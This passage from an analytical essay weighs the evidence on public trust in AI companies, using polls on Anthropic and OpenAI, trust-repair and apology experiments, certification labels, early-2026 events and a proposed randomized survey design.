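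Other parts of the argument are weaker. The article says that AI companies commission evaluations, but METR accepts no payment from them. It also criticizes METR's chief executive for supporting open borders and another researcher for proposing limits on Trump's Facebook account. Such views might affect someone's judgement about what chatbots should be allowed to say, but they have little bearing on whether a model can break into another company's computers.

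The reaction to Anthropic's leaked bill was a good test of whether the network protects Anthropic. Calvin, whose group had clashed with OpenAI a year earlier, said that the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim's article appeared in Transformer, which depends on Coefficient and so indirectly on Anthropic shareholders. Suppose an observer thought it 50% likely that the network shields Anthropic from criticism. If such open attacks had an 80% chance of happening in an independent network and a 20% chance in one that shields the company, the observer's estimate should fall to 20%. The reaction is much weaker evidence on whether the field exaggerates the danger, because people who fear AI would attack a weak safety bill no matter who wrote it.

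## Testing which evidence changes minds

An organization can turn down contracts, give evaluators access and publish its draft bills without improving anyone's opinion of it. Researchers can measure whether such evidence persuades people. But a safety label that makes every lab look safer has failed, even if the public likes it, because some labs won't deserve the extra trust.

### What each audience can see

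| Audience | What it can observe | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| General public | Headlines, advertisements and its own use of chatbots | Vote, or use or avoid a product |
| Customers | Reliability, prices, and whether the company sticks to its contract terms | Buy, renew or leave |
| Regulators and legislators | Safety frameworks, incident reports, testimony and draft bills | Grant or withhold authority |
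| Prospective staff | Pay, exit agreements and private talks with current and former employees | Join, decline or resign |
| Safety researchers | Technical reports, their own tests of released models, and often friends at the lab | Cooperate or criticize |
| Hostile critics | Legal filings, leaks and old promises | Publish, campaign or sue |

Most of the evidence that would interest a safety researcher never reaches the public. In Morning Consult polling published in Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026), 73% of American adults had no opinion on whether to trust Anthropic. Most respondents to Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026) knew too little about specific AI companies to tell them apart. Someone who can't distinguish Anthropic from OpenAI won't notice that one of them has given its evaluator better terms on redactions. A lab that wants such evidence to affect public opinion has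 to convince the journalists and researchers the public hears from.

### Why people use what they don't trust

People often act differently from what they tell pollsters. In Morning Consult's tracking, the share of Americans who used AI chatbots rose from 31% in May 2024 to 49% in April 2026. Average *net trust* in ten AI brands (the percentage who trust a brand minus the percentage who distrust it) peaked at about 12 in October 2025 and fell to 8.5 by April 2026. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans disliked AI companies and their leaders, although many used AI regularly, even for health questions.

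These people aren't necessarily being inconsistent. A customer who asks Claude to fix a spreadsheet relies on its ability and can check the result, so the company's motives hardly matter. Sales are poor evidence that customers think a lab is sincere. Taking a job at a lab is also ambiguous evidence, because the pay is high. Outsiders learn more from a resignation on principle, since the person gives up money, but most of the staff who stay could have many reasons for doing so.

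Letting a company decide comes closest to trust as management scholars define it, because it makes the public vulnerable to the company's decisions. Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) asked 1,690 American adults whether they trusted Anthropic or the US government more to determine whether a model was safe. 14% chose Anthropic, 30% chose the government, and 56% said they were not familiar enough with the situation. For such disputes in general, 49% wanted the government to have the final say and 15% wanted AI companies to. Many of the respondents use AI every week.

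### What surveys say about motives

Verasight also asked the most direct question about why AI companies propose regulations for their own industry. Some 43% of respondents said the proposals were primarily designed to benefit the companies, 9% said to protect the public, 15% said both equally, and 33% weren't sure. The wording may have affected the result a little, because the self-interest option gave one particular motive, to "favor established players and block competition", and respondents who suspected a different selfish motive had no option that fit. But even after a large correction, far more respondents would have chosen self-interest than public protection.

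Anthropic (2026), an interested party, commissioned the largest survey, for which the pollster YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans in November and December 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 20% for the federal government and 43% for independent experts. Anthropic had little to gain from inventing a result that embarrasses its industry, though it did use the findings to support its own policy proposals.

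Researchers at RAND found a similar preference for shared control. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, asked 2,000 adults in March and April 2025 whom they would trust most to "manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. More than half of those who chose a specific arrangement picked a multinational or a public-private partnership. But the most common single answer was "none of the above". The researchers treat that answer as having no opinion, but people who distrusted every option would also have chosen it.

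Outside testing has broad public support. In Verasight's survey, 89% favored requiring independent evaluators to review the most powerful systems before release, with almost no difference between the parties. Gallup found majorities for independent expert testing, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites polling in which Americans preferred it to direct testing by the government. But these answers are about an ideal evaluator. The pollsters didn't ask whether people would believe a METR report after learning that METR's staff have friends at the lab and that the lab can redact the report.

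### Comparing named companies and leaders

Two surveys that compare Anthropic with OpenAI appear to disagree. In the reputation ranking that Axios (2026) publishes with the Harris Poll, Anthropic came 15th and OpenAI 68th among the 100 most visible companies in America. Morning Consult asked in March and April 2026 whether people trusted each brand "to do the right thing", and the companies' net scores were almost equal. Anthropic scored 8 (17% trust minus 9% distrust) and OpenAI scored 9 (32% minus 23%).

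The difference comes mostly from who answered. In the Harris Poll (2026), people rated only companies they were at least somewhat familiar with, and each company received about 325 ratings. If we exclude people with no opinion from Morning Consult's figures, 65% of the rest trusted Anthropic and 58% trusted OpenAI. Anthropic therefore does better among the minority who know it. That could mean that its conduct impresses people who look closely, or that the people who have heard of it already liked AI.

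A poll of young adults seems to point the other way. *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a CNBC and Generation Lab survey that asked over 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34 whom they trusted "to act responsibly on AI". Some 69% didn't trust Sam Altman of OpenAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives, at only 35%. About three-quarters didn't trust Dario Amodei of Anthropic, according to *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (The News International, 2026). Most adults have no considered view of Anthropic, so it would be odd if so many had one of Amodei. The published results give only "trust" and "don't trust", so people who had never heard of him may well have been counted as not trusting him.

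Low figures can also come from a question's format. In Morning Consult's survey, only 13% of respondents agreed that AI companies are sincerely interested in limiting the harm their products do, but only 31% agreed that the companies put profit ahead of the public good. Most people endorsed neither statement, which is closer to having no opinion than to hostility.

### Experiments on repairing broken trust

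Surveys can't establish what would change these opinions. The best experiments on that question come from outside AI, so applying their results to labs takes some guesswork.

Peter Kim, Donald Ferrin and colleagues ran the best-known experiments on repairing trust for *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (2004). Participants played managers who watched a job interview with an accountant. They learned that she had been accused of filing an incorrect tax return in her last job, either because she didn't know the tax rules well enough (a lapse of competence) or because she wanted to please an important client (a lapse of integrity). She then apologized or denied responsibility. The apology repaired trust better after a lapse of competence, while the denial worked better after a lapse of integrity. If evidence of her guilt emerged later, though, participants trusted her more if she had apologized.

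The researchers attribute this to people weighing the two kinds of lapse differently. Even competent people make mistakes, so one mistake isn't very informative, and later successes can outweigh it. But honest people rarely deceive, so one deception seems to reveal what someone is like. Later honesty then counts for little, because dishonest people are also honest most of the time.

Likelihood ratios show how much harder it can be to offset evidence of dishonesty than evidence of incompetence, as two invented examples illustrate. In the first, a good evaluator botches 10% of its tests and a poor one botches 30%. One botched test triples the odds that an evaluator is poor, and four or five sound tests cancel that out. In the second, an honest lab hides one bad result in 1,000 and a dishonest lab hides one in ten. One hidden result multiplies the odds that a lab is dishonest by 100. Each bad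 result the lab reports openly raises the odds that it is honest by a factor of only 1.11 (0.999/0.9), so it would take about 44 of them to offset the hidden one.

*Promises and Lies* (2006), a laboratory study by Maurice Schweitzer, John Hershey and Eric Bradlow, supports this reasoning. Players in a money game lost trust in a partner who treated them badly, but regained it after the partner's run of good behavior. A promise to change sped up the recovery. When the partner had also deceived them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same run of good behavior.

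These results give labs a reason to describe lapses of integrity as lapses of competence. Altman said he hadn't known about the equity terms in OpenAI's exit agreements, which made them sound like an oversight until his signature turned up on related documents. If the accountant experiments apply, that sequence did more damage than a full admission at the start would have. The results also imply that a guilty lab that expected never to be caught would do best to deny everything, so outsiders should give a denial little weight until someone has had a chance to check it.

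Amodei has proposed a different way for AI companies to regain trust. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduced in August, he rejected a positive marketing campaign and wrote that "the thing that will work is actually curing cancer." A cure might make people like Anthropic much more, but it would mainly be evidence of ability rather than motives, since a lab that cared only about money would want a cure to sell just as much.

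#### Apologies that cost something

In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2022), Basil Halperin, Benjamin Ho, John List and Ian Muir tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers who had just had a late ride. They randomly varied whether customers received an apology, how it was worded and whether it came with a $5 coupon, then measured their spending on later rides. The coupon increased spending most, while an apology alone had little effect. Repeated apologies, or ones that promised to do better, could be worse than sending nothing.

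An apology sometimes works better than money. Johannes Abeler and colleagues found in *The Power of Apology* (2010) that about 45% of dissatisfied eBay customers withdrew a bad review after a seller's plain apology, compared with about 23% of those offered a few euros to do so. The result probably differs from Uber's because Uber's coupon came with no conditions, while the eBay seller offered money in exchange for withdrawing the review, so a costly gesture may backfire if it looks like a bribe.

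OpenAI used both kinds of gesture in response to the anger over its Pentagon deal. According to Bulldog Reporter (2026), Altman called the rollout "opportunistic and sloppy", and the company tightened the contract and reportedly offered a free month to subscribers who tried to cancel. Tightening the contract was more convincing because it limited what OpenAI could do later. The free month was closer to the few euros offered by the eBay seller. Nobody randomized who received what, so we can't tell which part worked, or whether any did.

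#### Certification labels

The experiment closest to AI safety tested labels certifying that an auditor had found an AI system trustworthy. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, cites this 2023 Swiss study, in which Nicolas Scharowski and colleagues interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302. The labels increased both trust and willingness to use the system, especially when the stakes were high. But the study used imagined situations involving AI products, and it didn't test whether a label would improve people's opinion of the company's motives.

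It also couldn't test whether the labeled systems deserved the extra trust. Benjamin Edelman studied this problem in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications* (2011), using data on website safety. Sites with a privacy seal from TRUSTe, the best-known certifier, were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one. TRUSTe checked applicants only lightly, and untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a seal. The pollution auditors in Gujarat failed in much the same way while the factories chose and paid them. If people trust a label regardless of who awards it, a lenient certifier can do more harm than no certifier.

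### Three events and what people said afterward

Real events are a more realistic test than imagined ones. Three examples from early 2026 are a weakened promise, a costly refusal and a critical outside report.

Anthropic weakened its promise on February 24 by dropping its commitment to pause. Williams and Freund, who had always doubted that the company would pause, came to see the change more favorably, while some other observers lost faith in every lab's promises. They reacted differently partly because they started with different expectations. A broken promise does the most damage among people who believed it, and they are likely to have been the organization's supporters.

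Two days later Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms. In Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026), a poll of 1,541 registered voters from March 8 to 12, 47% sided with Anthropic and 31% with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. Among Democrats, 78% sided with the company, compared with 14% of Republicans. The poll measured which side people took in one dispute and had no earlier wave for comparison, so it doesn't show whether they trusted Anthropic more than before. If the refusal raised trust among Democrats and lowered it among Republicans, a national average could hide both effects.

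The refusal did not persuade some prominent skeptics. In *Don't Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) wrote on March 3 that the lesson wasn't that one AI company was more ethical than another, and that the country needed to renovate its democratic institutions. Better evidence of Anthropic's sincerity would hardly affect that argument, which applies to sincere companies too. Some people at rival companies reacted more warmly. Bulldog Reporter described "fuming" staff at OpenAI and an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided", and DesignRush's *The OpenAI-Anthropic Pentagon Divide and Its Impact on Agency AI Strategy* reported that OpenAI's robotics leader resigned within days of the deal. It is unclear how many of these people already agreed with Anthropic about military AI.

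The critical report was METR's May review of Anthropic's argument about automated research. Gyges's essay against METR came out four months later. One harsh review could not have answered the essay's complaints about METR's size and Anthropic's power to end the arrangement, though it might have reassured people who thought METR was too friendly. Anyone trying to persuade a critic should first find out whether the critic doubts the organization's honesty, its ability or its right to decide.

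### Why before-and-after comparisons mislead

Anthropic's revenue growth is weak evidence that its refusal won customers' trust. Fast Company (2026) reported in mid-March that the company's annualized revenue had nearly doubled, from $9 billion to almost $20 billion, and called this "not a coincidence" but the reward for trust defended under pressure. However, the $9 billion figure dates from the end of 2025, about two months before the refusal, when Anthropic was already growing very fast. Many of its customers are also businesses that had been buying more AI for other reasons.

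The Harris ranking has a similar problem. Axios mentioned the refusal right after reporting Anthropic's high rank, but the survey ran from February 13 to March 3, so about two-thirds of its days came before the refusal. The weakened promise also came in the last week of the survey, 48 hours apart from the refusal, so nobody could separate the effects of the two events.

Morning Consult's tracker is better because the company asks the same question every month. It collects between 700 and 5,000 responses per brand each time. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust in Anthropic rose by 1.4 points while OpenAI's fell by 2.2. Even with 5,000 responses, chance could easily produce a change of 2 points, so Anthropic's rise may not be real. Comparing the two companies removes trends that affect the whole industry and gives Anthropic a relative gain of 3.6 points. But OpenAI is an imperfect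 comparison because it took the contract that Anthropic lost. Google's Gemini gained 6 points over the same year, more than any other brand, which principled refusals can't explain.

Opinion also moves without an obvious cause. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. OpenAI's admirers could credit this 10-point rise in net favorability to the company's restraint in canceling GPT-6.1 Astra just before the October survey, but the White House Accord, new products or sampling error could explain it equally well. An Anthropic researcher's widely read resignation in September should have pushed opinion the other way.

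Asking people to predict their own reactions avoids the problem of timing, but people are often wrong about what would change their minds. Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults in August about a pause in AI development to allow more careful evaluation of each model. A pause would increase trust in AI companies for 51% of them, though only 18% said it would do so by a lot. Respondents were also imagining a pause without the arguments over motives that would surround a real one. Even so, the 18% figure gives labs reason to doubt that one sacrifice would transform their reputations.

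### A better study

Random assignment solves most of these problems. Verasight used it for another question in its June survey, about a proposal to make AI companies give half their stock to a public fund. A random half of the respondents read that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it, and 64% of them supported it. The others read only that "a Senator" had, and 69% supported it. The 5-point gap comes either from his name or from chance differences between the groups. With about 840 people in each group, the gap is barely large enough to rule out chance.

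The same method could compare kinds of evidence about motives. Six random groups would read the same short description of an invented AI company, and five of them would learn one more fact:

1. Nothing more.
2. The company has published a statement of safety principles.
3. It promised to publish a set of test results by a certain date, and did.
4. An evaluator that it chose and paid approved its latest model.
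5. An evaluator that a state agency assigned at random approved the model, and a second one repeated the tests.
6. It refused a contract on safety grounds, and its audited accounts confirm a large loss.

Everyone would then answer a slightly reworded question from *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) on whether the creators of an AI model "put safety over profits". They could answer yes, no or not sure, and the main outcome would be the share who say yes. The most revealing comparison is between groups 4 and 5. If both kinds of approval raise trust equally, the public can't distinguish a weak audit from a strong one, and legislators will have to set the standard because market pressure won't produce one.

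The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

*n* = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares answering yes in the two groups, *a* depends on how strictly the study limits false alarms, and *b* depends on its chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose 15% of the first group say yes and a useful piece of evidence would raise that to 20%. The study compares five groups with the first, so it should use a strict threshold of 1% for each comparison, which makes *a* 2.58. An 80% chance of detecting the effect makes *b* 0.84. The study then needs about 1,350 people per group, or 8,100 in total. If the true effect were only 2 points, it would need almost 8,000 per group, so a null result from a smaller survey would be weak evidence that there is no effect.

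Using an invented company keeps existing opinions from affecting the results, but it makes the task artificial. A second study should therefore use real labs and real money. Each participant could receive $5 and bet any part of it on whether a named lab will keep a public promise due within three months. These bets would measure trust better than stated opinions do, and once the deadlines passed, the researchers would learn which evidence had made the bets more accurate. They should also question participants again after a few weeks, because an effect that disappears by then is of little use.

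Safety researchers and critics are too few for a study of that size, but they have more detailed opinions. An evaluator could recruit about 280 of them and ask each for the probability that a lab's risk claim is correct. It could then send the lab's new report to a random half a week early and ask everyone again before publication. This sample is large enough to detect an average shift of 5 percentage points if individual changes typically vary by about 15. Some recipients would probably leak the report, so it should contain nothing that could affect a share price. The evaluator could also ask each critic beforehand to write down what would change their mind. Some will name a document the lab could easily publish. Others will say that nothing would, and the lab can stop trying to persuade them.

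### Comparing six kinds of evidence

The ratings below assume a well-known lab and an outsider with no inside access. The third column of ratings is the least certain, because most of its entries come from other fields or from what people say they would do.

| Evidence | Cost of faking | Ease of checking | Evidence that it shifts trust | Commonest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of conflicts | Low, since an organization can leave out a tie | Good for money in public filings, poor for friendships | Mixed: in experiments, readers discounted sound work too, and disclosure made some advisers exaggerate more | It comes late or leaves out the largest tie |
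| Independent boards | Low for a body that only advises, high for one that can block a release | Good for the written rules, poor for whether the body ever uses its power | Indirect: Americans trust independent experts far more than AI companies | The board gives way in an open fight |
| Promises | Low if vague, high if breaking them forfeits money | Good if they name a trigger, a deadline and a judge | Some: in a laboratory game, a promise sped up recovery, but less so after deception | The organization weakens them before they become costly |
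| Track records | High, because they take years to build | Good for public promises, poor for internal ones | Some: in the same game, consistent good behavior restored trust unless there had been deception | Many easy promises hide a few important failures |
| Outside evaluation | Low if the lab picks and pays the evaluator, high if someone else does | Fair, but redactions can hide the best evidence | Fair: labels raised trust in a Swiss study, and 89% of Americans want independent review | The evaluator depends on the lab for access |
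| Costly restraint | High if the loss is real | Good for the act, poor for what it cost | Suggestive: half of Americans say a pause would raise their trust, but no real case gives a clean test | It also works as advertising |
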